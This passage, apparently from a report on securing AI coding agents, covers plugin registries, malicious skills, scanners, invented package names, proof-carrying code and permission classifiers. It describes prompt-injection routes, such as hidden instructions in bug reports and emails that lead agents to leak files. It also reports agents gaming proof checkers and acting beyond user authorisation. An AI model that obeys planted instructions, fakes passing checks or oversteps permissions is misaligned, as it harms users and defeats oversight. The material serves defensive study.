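A harmful library can pass all three checks. Suppose the author of the date library adds code that sends the user's passwords to a private server, then releases the new version in the usual way. The hash matches the registry's record, the signature is valid because the author made it, and the provenance record correctly links the package to its public source code, which contains the harmful lines.

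Checking signed provenance stops an outsider from swapping the file or publishing under the author's name, and it shows an investigator which source code to read. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), a study of a plugin registry, also notes that signed provenance is a narrow certification that does not cover safety.

A trustworthy author can also release a risky plugin. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a plugin for controlling a Roku television device, published by a known maintainer of the agent it was written for. The plugin worked as advertised but could also receive commands through channels that its documentation did not properly disclose.

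### How a registry admits a plugin

Most of the evidence concerns skills, which are folders of plain-language instructions for an agent, sometimes with scripts. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, has a public registry of skills called ClawHub. Xiong and Zhang counted 33,399 listings there in March and 65,175 in June.

A carefully curated registry would handle the developer's issue-tracker plugin as follows:

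1. **Submission.** The publisher uploads the plugin and proves control of the name it will appear under.
2. **Scan.** Automatic tools search the files for known malware, risky code and suspicious instructions.
3. **Review.** A person or a model compares the plugin's powers with its purpose, and asks, for example, why an issue tracker needs access to saved passwords.
4. **Version pinning.** The registry records the approved version and its hash, and the developer's gate admits only that file.
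5. **Re-check on update.** The gate refuses a new version until it has passed its own scan and review.
6. **Revocation.** If the plugin proves harmful, the registry withdraws it and tells gates to block it. Deleting the listing alone would leave installed copies running.

OpenClaw says that VirusTotal, which combines results from about 70 antivirus engines, scans every skill published on ClawHub, its skill marketplace. VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* explains that ClawHub looks up the skill's hash and uploads the files for analysis if VirusTotal has no result for it. ClawHub blocks downloads of skills flagged as malicious and puts a warning on suspicious ones, according to Cyber Security News' *OpenClaw Partners with VirusTotal to Secure AI Agent Skill Marketplace*.

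By the end of May 2026, ClawHub also used a static analyser and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that assesses a skill's instructions and the powers it requests. A language model then reads all the results, along with information about the skill's origin, and gives a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, list signing as proposed but not yet implemented.

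The official registry for MCP servers does much less vetting. Its moderation policy describes the registry as "quite permissive" and says it removes only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. Publishers must prove that they control the account or internet domain in their server's name. The documentation for the protocol, which Anthropic created, leaves scanning server code to others, such as marketplaces that reuse the listings. Vaquill, a legal AI vendor, warns buyers in an October 2026 guide that a listing in the registry does not mean anyone has vetted the server.

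A listing there is therefore evidence of origin, and a company that wants an allowlist has to arrange the scans and reviews itself. Some vendors sell this service. PolicyLayer, for example, says it checks the JavaScript registry npm for new versions every ten minutes and rescans a server when its version or set of tools changes.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

In early February 2026, ClawHub let anyone upload skills (The Hacker News, 2026). The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on the registry and found 341 malicious ones (12%). It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

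These skills had professional-looking documentation with instructions to install a helper program first. The helper was malware that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Because the malware was stored elsewhere, a scan of the skills' own files would not have found it. The Windows version was also in a password-protected archive, which antivirus programs cannot normally open.

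Two skills outside the campaign hid a backdoor in the middle of working code for searching a prediction market. The backdoor ran only when someone used the search, so a test that just installed the skill would have missed it.

By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. Koi offers a tool that detects such skills, so it has an interest in the problem, but independent researchers found the same pattern. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public sources. Of these, 86% used a fake prerequisite, and two accounts had published 81%. Blocking those two accounts would have removed most of the collection, but someone would have had to identify them first.

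### How common harmful plugins are

Later surveys found far lower rates of malicious skills than Koi did. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 (0.2%). In *MalSkills* (2026), a detection tool flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills, and human reviewers confirmed that 400 were malicious (0.3% of the collection). Both rates are lower bounds because the researchers confirmed only what their tools had found.

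The share of skills flagged is much higher when a survey counts security weaknesses as well as malice. TechInformed reports that the security company Snyk found critical flaws that exposed passwords or keys in 283 of 3,984 ClawHub skills (7%). ClawHub's automated review labelled 206 of 67,453 skills (0.3%) malicious and another 25,504 (38%) suspicious, meaning that users should review them before trusting them.

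*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) argues for measuring malicious intent and risky capability separately, since a well-meant skill can still have dangerous capabilities. Capability alone is a poor reason to refuse a skill, because that rule would block most skills. Xiong and Zhang found signs of at least one sensitive capability, such as running commands or using the network, in 85% of the skills they could read.

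### What scanners catch and miss

Scanning does not keep every malicious skill out of a registry. *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported ones in three registries, including ClawHub, that claimed to run security checks.

Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Their own system generated most of the malicious ones, and it kept a generated skill only if the intended harm occurred when an agent ran it in a sandbox. Five of the results show the range:

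| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 64 (2%) | 937 (23%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 287 (7%) | 1,465 (37%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 527 (13%) | 620 (16%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 2,814 (71%) | 82 (2%) |
| VirusTotal | 3,093 (78%) | 4 (0.1%) |

The top three scanners use a language model to read a skill's instructions and scripts together. They miss fewer attacks but often flag harmless skills that install helper programs or ask for access keys, because attacks do the same things.

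If 3 in every 1,000 submitted skills were malicious, Sentry's scanner would flag about 236, and only 3 of those would be malicious. A registry that used it would need a second, more careful review of everything flagged. VirusTotal would flag one or two skills and miss most of the malicious ones.

The mix of attacks can change the ranking. On the 703 skills collected from public sources, VirusTotal missed 12% instead of 78%, because most of them delivered malware that antivirus engines recognise. It caught only 3 of the 33 that stole passwords or keys directly.

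Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's scanners with the judgement of two reviewers, who labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The language-model scanner missed 39% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a human check, while VirusTotal missed 75% and the static analyser missed 78%. Their false-flag rates were 19%, 15% and 5%, respectively. A skill did not have to be malicious to need a check, and the sample came from only 276 skills with complete, unchanged files, so the figures do not describe the whole registry.

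Combining scanners has limited benefit. In Koc and colleagues' data, 82% of the flagged skills had a flag from only one of the three scanners. By their counts, refusing every skill with at least one flag would block 37% of the skills that ClawHub classified as clean and still admit 50 of the 206 it classified as malicious. ClawHub's verdicts came from a language model that had access to the scanners' results, so they are not an independent standard.

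### Lists of known malicious packages

A scanner can also check a package against a blocklist, in this case a database of known malware. The database lists specific packages, so it rarely blocks harmless ones, but it doesn't include a new malicious package until someone finds and reports it and the report is published. If a gate updates its copy of the database once a week, the delay can be up to a week longer.

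Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, recorded package names that AI models had made up in late April 2026. By early November, someone had registered one of these names on npm with malware, and npm had removed the package. The time from registration to removal was therefore at most about six months, but anyone who installed the package before it was discovered got no warning from a list. Removal from the main registry may not end the danger, since Koc and colleagues cite a study that found malicious Python packages still available from mirror sites after their discovery.

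### Package names that models invent

A model writing code sometimes recommends a package that does not exist. If an attacker has registered that name, an agent that follows the recommendation installs the attacker's code. Registering a name is easy because anyone with an email address can publish on npm or PyPI, the main Python registry, and neither reviews first-time uploads. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with naming this attack "slopsquatting".

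In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models from 2023 and 2024 invented package names. They tested 16 models on 576,000 code samples. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of their package references and open models invented 21.7%. The models made up 205,474 different names.

Churilov gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package references. The gap between open and commercial models had disappeared among these five, of which only DeepSeek V3.2 was open, but the lowest rate was no lower than the best from 2024. Earlier versions of the paper gave rates about a quarter higher, partly because they counted some correct import statements as errors. The study did not cover agents that can search a registry before answering, and these may make fewer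 mistakes.

The five models had 104 invented names in common. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of four AI companies at once, although the registries' rules prevent outsiders from registering some of the names. Attackers do not yet seem to be doing this on a large scale. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (1%) were registered within about six months, some possibly by researchers or defenders. At least 23 names had hosted malware before the models suggested them.

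In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested five models that run on a user's own computer. The models made up package names at rates of up to 10% on routine coding and 40% to 73% on prompts designed to provoke them, so the prompt affected the rate more than the choice among the five models did.

Checking that a package exists before installing it does not protect against an attacker who has registered a name invented by a model, because the package then passes the check. If nobody has registered the name, the installation simply fails anyway. Raj and Sahu therefore add a classifier that examines the package's name and registry record. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring the model's output as it is generated, to prevent invented names altogether. If the monitor took its list of valid names from the live registry, an attacker could defeat it too by registering an invented name.

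An allowlist of approved packages avoids this weakness, because it refuses an invented name whether or not anyone has registered it.

### Changes after approval

A pinned hash protects only the files that someone hashed, so the operators of ClawHavoc could replace their malware without changing the skills that led users to it. Guo and colleagues describe another skill that changed a coding agent's settings so that every later session downloaded and ran code from the attacker's server, even if the user never used the skill again.

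A package can also change while its name stays the same. Some MCP servers come as container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. The MCP Registry lets a publisher identify an image by a tag, such as a version number, or by a digest, which is a hash. The publisher can later attach the same tag to a different image, but a digest always identifies the same one.

If an MCP server runs on the publisher's computers, the developer has no file to hash. In an attack called a rug pull, the publisher gets a server approved with harmless tools and then changes them. A gate can store a hash of the tool descriptions and require new approval when they change, but this won't catch a publisher who changes what the tools do without changing their descriptions.

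Pinning also delays security fixes until someone has checked the new version. By June 2026, 41% of ClawHub's listings had more than one version, so re-checking updates is a substantial part of a registry's work.

### Instructions in plain language

The effect of a sentence in a skill depends on which model processes it, what the user has asked for and what else is in the model's context, whereas a programming language fixes what each instruction in a script does. When Guo and colleagues ran the malicious skills they had generated, 94.5% of those with harmful code did the intended harm, compared with 75.8% of those with harmful instructions. For instructions hidden in comments or invisible characters, the figure was 62.5%. A harmless test run is weak evidence that a skill is safe, because another model may follow instructions that the tested model did not.

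Plain-language attacks are also harder for most scanners to detect. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99% of the attacks in code but 75% of those in instructions. For Cisco's scanner without a language model, the figures were 47% and 19%. Sentry's scanner caught 98% of the attacks in instructions, at the price of its many false flags. (The paper's abstract says that the strongest scanner "collapses" on these attacks, but the detailed results contradict this.)

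Skills are hard to verify because harmless ones also tell an agent what role to take, how to answer and which programs to install. Whether such an instruction is hostile depends on whether it serves the skill's stated purpose. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says a malicious skill doesn't need to exploit a technical flaw, because it can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to.

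An attacker can also split the harm between a skill's instructions and its script, so that neither has to look malicious by itself. In some of Guo and colleagues' tests, the instructions told the agent to prepare a file, and a script then used that file to do the damage.

### Harm from combinations

Two plugins can cause harm together even if each passed its own review and works exactly as described. Suppose a developer has a plugin that reads the issue tracker and adds one that publishes web pages. A stranger files a bug report containing hidden instructions. The agent reads the report through the first plugin, follows the instructions, and publishes the project's private files through the second.

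A package can exploit an approved agent in a similar way. @IT describes an attack on Nx, a tool for managing software projects, in which malicious code told AI agents on the developer's computer to search for access keys. The agents were legitimate programs, and the code relied on their ability to read files for part of the search.

No registry can test every combination. ClawHub had 65,175 listings in June 2026, or about 2.1 billion possible pairs. A developer with ten plugins has only 45 pairs to consider, and a gate that checks the calls to all ten could enforce Schneider's ban on sending after reading. But Microsoft says its toolkit checks each call separately and does not yet detect harmful sequences of individually allowed calls. The developer could also use a risky pair of plugins in separate sessions, with no shared files or memory, but the agent could not then do tasks that need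 both.

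## Can new code carry proof that it is safe?

An agent's new patch is not on any list, but it can come with evidence of what it does. Instead of keeping a list of programs, a gate can admit any program that comes with a certificate, which is evidence that a small trusted checker can confirm. The gate does not have to find the evidence itself or rely on the author being trustworthy.

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes the best-known version of this idea. Necula calls whoever supplies a program the producer and whoever runs it the consumer.

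1. The consumer publishes a safety policy. It lists the operations that a program may use, the condition that must hold before each one, and the facts that the program may rely on when it starts.
2. The producer runs a standard procedure over the code, which combines the conditions for all its operations into one logical statement, the verification condition. If this statement is true, the program obeys the policy on every input.
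3. The producer proves the verification condition and attaches the proof to the program.
4. The consumer computes the verification condition again from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement. If it does, the program can run any number of times without further checks.

If someone alters the code in transit, its verification condition usually changes and the old proof is no longer valid for it. If the proof is still valid, the altered program also obeys the policy. Necula considered signatures weaker evidence than such a proof.

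A coding agent would be the producer, and the developer's gate would be the consumer. Hidden instructions in a bug report could still make the agent write a harmful patch, but if the patch broke the policy, the agent could not attach a valid proof that it complied.

### Writing only inside the workspace

Suppose the policy lets a program write files only inside the developer's workspace folder. The only operation for this is `write(path, text)`, with the condition `inside(path)`, meaning that the path leads to a place in the workspace. The policy also lets proofs use the rule that if `plain(name)` is true, so is `inside(workspace/name)`. A plain name is a file name that contains no slash and is neither `.` (the current folder) nor `..` (the folder above it).

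A program called `save_report` stores some text under a name that the user types:

```
1  if plain(name):
2      write(workspace/name, text)
3  return
```

The procedure works backwards from the last line, as Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, explain for machine code:

| Point in the program | What must be true there |
|---|---|
| Before line 3 | Nothing, because the policy makes no demands on a finished program |
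| Before line 2 | `inside(workspace/name)` |
| Before line 1 | If `plain(name)`, then `inside(workspace/name)` |

The verification condition is that the last row must hold for every possible name and text. This is identical to the policy's rule, so the proof is one line citing that rule, and the gate admits the program.

Another program, `save_note`, makes a file name out of a note's title:

```
1  name = ""
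2  for each character c in title:
3      if c is a letter or a digit: add c to name
4  write(workspace/(name + ".txt"), text)
```

Suppose a program builds `name` in a loop from letters and digits, then writes to a file called `name` plus `.txt` in the workspace. The program never writes outside the workspace, because letters and digits followed by `.txt` always form a plain file name. To prove this, the code's producer needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every round. Here the invariant is that `name` contains only letters and digits. Without it, the gate that checks proofs before code runs has no valid proof and rejects the program, even though it is harmless on every input.

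The producer can repair this by supplying the invariant and proving that each round preserves it. It can also put the test `if plain(name + ".txt")` before line 4, which makes the proof as short as the one for `save_report`. The test always succeeds, so its only effect is to add a little running time. Necula and Lee mention extra run-time checks as a way to simplify proofs. For a policy like this one, such checks also help with safe programs that have no proof of their own, since adding a test before every write makes the altered program easy to prove safe.

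The proof is reliable only if the policy describes the computer accurately. If the workspace contains a link to a folder elsewhere, a plain name can refer to a file outside the workspace, and the rule behind both proofs is false. The policy also restricts only where a program writes, so a program that puts a harmful script in the workspace passes. The script can then do damage when something else runs it.

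### Quick to check, slow to produce

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that an operating system's kernel runs on each network message to decide whether to pass it to an application. Their four filters had 8 to 47 instructions and no loops. Checking a proof took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds on a workstation of the time. The checker was about five pages of code, short enough for a sceptical consumer to rewrite.

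The certified filters ran about ten times as fast as standard filters, which the kernel interpreted while checking every memory access. On a network carrying 1,000 messages a second, a certified filter made up the time spent on its proof in little more than a second.

Finding the proofs was harder. It took 5 to 10 seconds per filter with a theorem prover that Necula and Lee called a toy, and a person sometimes had to add a fact about arithmetic to the prover. They named proof generation as one of the most serious obstacles to wider use.

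### Cheaper checks before loading

If the policy is simple enough, the consumer can check the code without help, and nobody has to write a proof. Type checking is a familiar example. A type system records what kind of value each part of a program handles, and the checker rejects code that mixes up these kinds, for instance by treating a number as a memory address. Necula compares safety proofs to types, and the prototype he built with Lee checks proofs by type checking.

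The Linux kernel applies a more complex check to eBPF programs, the successors of the older packet filters. Before loading one, its verifier follows the possible paths through the program and tracks which values are memory addresses and how large each number can be. It rejects the program if any path might access forbidden memory, or if it cannot establish that the program will finish. Programmers sometimes have to add a redundant test, like the one in `save_note`, to get a correct program accepted.

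Since the kernel does this analysis itself, the producer doesn't have to supply a proof, but the consumer has to trust a much larger checker. The eBPF verifier has more than 10,000 lines of code. In 2020 and 2021, researchers reported mistakes in how it calculated the range of values a number could have. These mistakes let programs pass the check and then take control of the machine.

WebAssembly, a program format designed for web browsers, combines a check before code runs with limits while it runs. A validator checks each module once to confirm that every instruction receives values of the right type and every jump has a permitted target. The validator cannot check addresses that the module calculates as it runs, so the runtime confines them to the module's own memory. A module can call only the outside functions that its host supplies, so it cannot open files unless one of those functions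 does.

A host can also give the module a reference to one folder and nothing else. This is the principle of a capability system, in which a program can act only on resources for which it holds an unforgeable reference. With a reference to the workspace, `save_report` and `save_note` would both run without proofs, and writes elsewhere would fail. The developer's JavaScript tests would need adapting first, because they were written for an ordinary operating system.

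A gate can screen generated Python by parsing it into a syntax tree, collecting every import and function call, and refusing the code if any of them is not on an allowlist. Costa (2025), in *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping*, recommends this for a customer-support agent that writes its own tools. His list would permit modules for mathematics and for reading structured data, but exclude those that control the operating system or open network connections. He would also ban features that run text as code, since these could load a module without an ordinary import.

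Costa's prototype used a weaker check, a blocklist of dangerous strings such as `sudo`, which can flag a word in a harmless comment. Parsing avoids that false alarm, but the module list would still wrongly block a tool that imports the operating-system module only to join two parts of a file name. Costa reports no test of the recommended version.

### Models that write the proofs

Language models can now do much of the work that held proof-carrying code back. Most tests of this ability use one of three systems. Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a tool for Rust, hand most of the reasoning to an automatic solver. Lean requires a complete proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A Lean proof is closer to Necula's certificate because anyone can check it without trusting the tool that found it.

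Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The paper's abstract reports the share of tasks that at least one model solved, which was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model for each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%.

*VeriContest* (2026) is a collection of about 1,000 competitive-programming problems in Rust, with specifications and proofs that experts have validated. It separates the stages of the work. GPT-5.5 had the highest scores of the ten models that its creators tested, with one attempt per problem:

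| Given | Asked for | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Code | 92% |
| Description | Specification | 48% |
| Specification and code | Proof | 14% |
| Description | All three | 5% |

Agents have since improved on the low score for proofs. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the problems into 1,325 Lean theorems, and agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. In a second run, a cheaper model tried every theorem first and Opus tried only the ones it failed to prove, which cut the recorded cost to $643.

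Unlike GPT-5.5, the agents had worked examples and could check and revise each proof up to 40 times. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also ran Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. These reference proofs had been public since May 2026, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

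The result comes from the company that makes the verifier, and it assumes the specifications are correct. Serbanuta and colleagues report that none of their translated specifications was wrong or weakened. By their breakdown, though, they validated 658 of the 1,007 with tests and checked another 211 in other ways. The remaining 138 were in groups that they only sampled.

Larger projects are harder to verify. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) turned 43 real software projects into Lean tasks with 2,705 specifications, and asked agents to write the code and prove every specification within 90 minutes. GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the projects, and 10 projects were not completed by any agent. A gate that required every proof would have rejected a nearly finished project entirely, including the parts already proved. Newer models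 may do better, and Ye and colleagues did not test the one that solved *VeriContest*.

An agent that writes both the code and the proof can choose code that is easy to prove. In five cases, the agents replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. They proved all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code. Letting agents choose the code may therefore reduce how often safe code is blocked for lack of a proof, but the programs would run slower.

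Agents also try to get past the checker without a valid proof. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen for proofs that switched the checker off or replaced the specification with one that is always true. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the grader rejected 14% of GPT-5.5's unproved specifications as cheating. One of the grader's defences is an allowlist of axioms, the statements that a proof may use without proving them. Serbanuta and colleagues permit only Lean's three standard axioms, which fits Ranum's case for allowlists because the permitted items are few and fixed.

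For now, these results apply more to Dafny, Lean and Rust than to the JavaScript and shell commands in the date-parsing example. Most of the tasks also require a proof of full correctness, which is harder than proving that a program follows a policy about where it may write.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what people wanted. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny code and a tool converts it to Python. On one set of simple tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the part of a specification that defines what the result must be. Only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately stated specification.

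The acceptance rate was high because there was little to prove. The system's prompt gave the model examples with no postcondition, along with tests that Dafny assumed were true instead of proving. Dafny still confirmed some useful facts, including that the programs finish. Vempaty and colleagues add that a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification, so 1.9% is not the share of meaningful proofs.

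Their own system rejects any program whose postcondition does not refer to the stated specification. Depending on the benchmark, 11% to 15% of the programs that passed still failed hidden tests, most likely because their specifications were too weak. In one of their examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result is not negative, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it.

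A specification can also be too narrow. *Spec-Harness* (2026) examines a model-written specification for a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. For lower-case letters, it required only that the result be some capital letter, so turning "a" into "Q" would have satisfied it. The specification also excluded inputs such as "+", which the function handles correctly. The verifier accepted both this specification and an empty one.

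Models make a different mistake when they see the code before writing the specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), the verifier sometimes accepted incorrect code because the specification was wrong. The faulty code had misled the model in over half of these cases, and in 82% of them for GPT-5.5. This was not the usual outcome, since most of the other incorrect programs did not pass verification, but it is the one that matters to a gate because the gate would let the incorrect code run.

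People also write faulty specifications. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations from another language. Some of the weak specifications came from the human-written originals. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to meet, or that two specifications contradict each other. This exposed several errors that manual review had missed, but it cannot detect a specification that is wrong yet possible to meet.

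Necula's arrangement avoids part of this problem because the code's consumer writes the policy. An agent cannot weaken "writes only inside the workspace" to make its proof easier, and people can examine one policy far more carefully than a new specification for every patch. But a proof that a patch follows this policy shows less than a proof that it meets its own specification. A patch that parses every date wrongly would pass as long as it writes nothing outside the workspace.

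### Formal policies for an agent's actions

The same methods can check an agent's tool calls instead of its code. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a model turns a plain-language security request into a policy function, a short program that decides whether to allow an action. For a hospital's question-answering agent, the function might receive a user's role and a database name, and return "deny" if that role isn't allowed to read that database.

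Before the agent starts work, the model also writes formal constraints for the function that will check the agent's actions. A validator asks the user about anything ambiguous, automatic tests look for errors, and a verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the function meets the constraints. If the proof fails, the model revises its work and tries again. Once the agent is running, the function checks each action before it happens and can block it, end the whole task or ask the agent for a new plan.

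The proof shows only that the function matches the constraints. If the model misinterpreted the request, a function that passes the proof can still enforce the wrong rule. When no user is available to answer the validator's questions, the system picks the most plausible interpretation itself. Another model extracts the function's inputs from the agent's data at run time, and if it names the wrong database, the function checks the wrong action even though its logic is correct.

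*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses formal reasoning to control changes to an allowlist. It did well on short tasks and badly on tasks that nobody can plan in advance. The paper gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. A model writes the first policy, which permits only a search for that email. The list includes a summary of recent messages on the user's Slack account, so the model proposes permission to read email and post to Slack.

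Progent passes each proposed policy to a solver, which determines whether the policy would allow any tool call that the current one blocks. If so, the change needs approval. If the new policy only removes permissions, for example by limiting Slack messages to one recipient, it takes effect immediately. If a hidden instruction in an email tricks the model into proposing a policy that lets it forward the inbox to a stranger, the solver detects the added permission and the approver can refuse it.

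Without approval, the set of permitted calls can only shrink, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. The solver can decide whether this holds for every policy because the rules are simple conditions on tool names and arguments, not arbitrary programs. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and 6% of policy updates needed approval.

The guarantee assumes that the first policy and every approved expansion are correct. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection to Progent and warns that hostile tool outputs may lead the update mechanism to relax the policy. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but Progent can also be set to approve all expansions automatically, and confinement then provides no protection. Progent doesn't check what the agent tells the user,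 because that is not a tool call.

### Can anyone define harm?

Some researchers hope to extend proofs from individual programs to whole AI systems. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that this is the only path to controllable AI once systems become much more capable than people. They reasoned that no system, however intelligent, can do what a sound proof rules out. In their view, an AI system could find both the software and the proof, and people would need to trust only a simple checker.

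*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, divides the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

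In the workspace example, the rule about plain names is the world model, and one unexpected link makes it false. Andrew Dickson raised the same problem on a larger scale in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that a proof applies to a model of the world, and that the most worrying threats involve things, such as human bodies and societies, that nobody can model or measure in enough detail.

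A proof can show that the software in a machine that makes DNA to order never makes a sequence on a list of known pathogens. But that list is a blocklist, and it omits every pathogen that nobody has described. A specification against making anything that would cause disease would cover those pathogens too, but verifying it would require predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does inside a human body.

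Supporters can reply that a proof can hold even if its world model is inexact, as long as the model treats every uncertain case as dangerous. The system would then refuse many harmless requests, and how much useful work it could still do is an open question in biology as well as logic. The reply also assumes that the modellers know where they are uncertain, and they did not know this in the case of the unexpected link.

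Both sides of the dispute accept that proofs about software work, but they disagree about how many serious harms people can express in terms that software can check. The rule "writes only inside the workspace" is easy to express this way, while "does not leak confidential plans" is hard because it depends on what a text reveals and who is entitled to know it. A proof could establish that an agent sends text only to approved addresses, but someone would still have to decide which addresses to approve and what the agent may send to each.

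## Can a person or a model judge what the lists leave open?

A three-list gate sends a person or a model every tool call that matches neither the allowlist nor the blocklist. People approve nearly everything an agent proposes, including plainly dangerous commands. Models catch far more of those commands, but they often miss calls that are harmful because they go slightly beyond what the user allowed.

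### What people approve

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in a test environment and answered permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers blocked the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic's auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

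The published figures also show how the decisions overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A gate that required approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier stopped alone.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed the same. Fatigue can explain only part of the testers' poor result, because about five in six dangerous commands got through even early on.

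Anthropic had a stake in the outcome, since it used the study to justify making auto mode the default. The setting was also artificial, because the testers had no code or data of their own to lose. A developer whose database is at risk may read a prompt more carefully. The 13.6% figure is therefore weak evidence about developers at work, although the gap between the testers and the classifier is very large.

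Records of ordinary use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most prompts concern harmless commands, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than commands, but users may also reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different design.

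Anthropic also compared manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

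Some users cannot tell what a command does, even when they are alert. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a post from OpenAI, lists both fatigue and lack of expertise as reasons people approve commands without understanding the consequences. Showing users fewer prompts would not make up for a lack of expertise.

### How auto mode decides

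Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it takes more initiative than the user wanted, makes an honest mistake, follows an attacker's instructions, or pursues a goal of its own. The company tuned auto mode's classifier to the first two, for which it had real examples. In one example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code repository), and the agent set out to delete branches on the shared server.

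Each tool call falls into one of three tiers:

1. Tools that only read or search run immediately, and so do commands that match a narrow allow rule written by the user.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately. Anthropic reasons that the developer can review them later through version control, which keeps a record of changes.
3. All other calls go to the classifier. These include most shell commands, web requests, calls to plugins, and changes to files outside the project.

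In the date-parsing example, the patch falls into the second tier, so the classifier does not judge it when the agent writes it. A standing rule for `npm test` puts the test run in the first tier. Installing the date library goes to the classifier. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* reports that auto mode allows installing packages the project has already declared by default, but this library is new to the project.

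The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it receives the same material again and reasons step by step before giving a final answer. Most harmless calls clear the first stage, so only a small share of them need the slower reasoning.

The classifier has to determine what a command would do, including what is in any script that the agent wrote earlier and now wants to run. It also has to determine whether the user authorised that action. Having a related goal does not count as authorisation, so a user who asks "Can we fix this?" has not given permission to make changes.

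### What the classifier does not receive

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. If it saw them, it might accept an agent's claim that a deletion is safe because the user approved it earlier. Fu and colleagues' router study somewhat supports this concern, since its model reviewers did worse against calls that came with a convincing context.

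Anthropic also withholds tool outputs from the classifier, because an attacker's instructions usually arrive through them. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a website, the classifier can refuse without reading the file, because the user never asked the agent to send them.

But the classifier also loses facts it may need. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel a particular job number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that number in a search or made it up. It also cannot check who owns the job.

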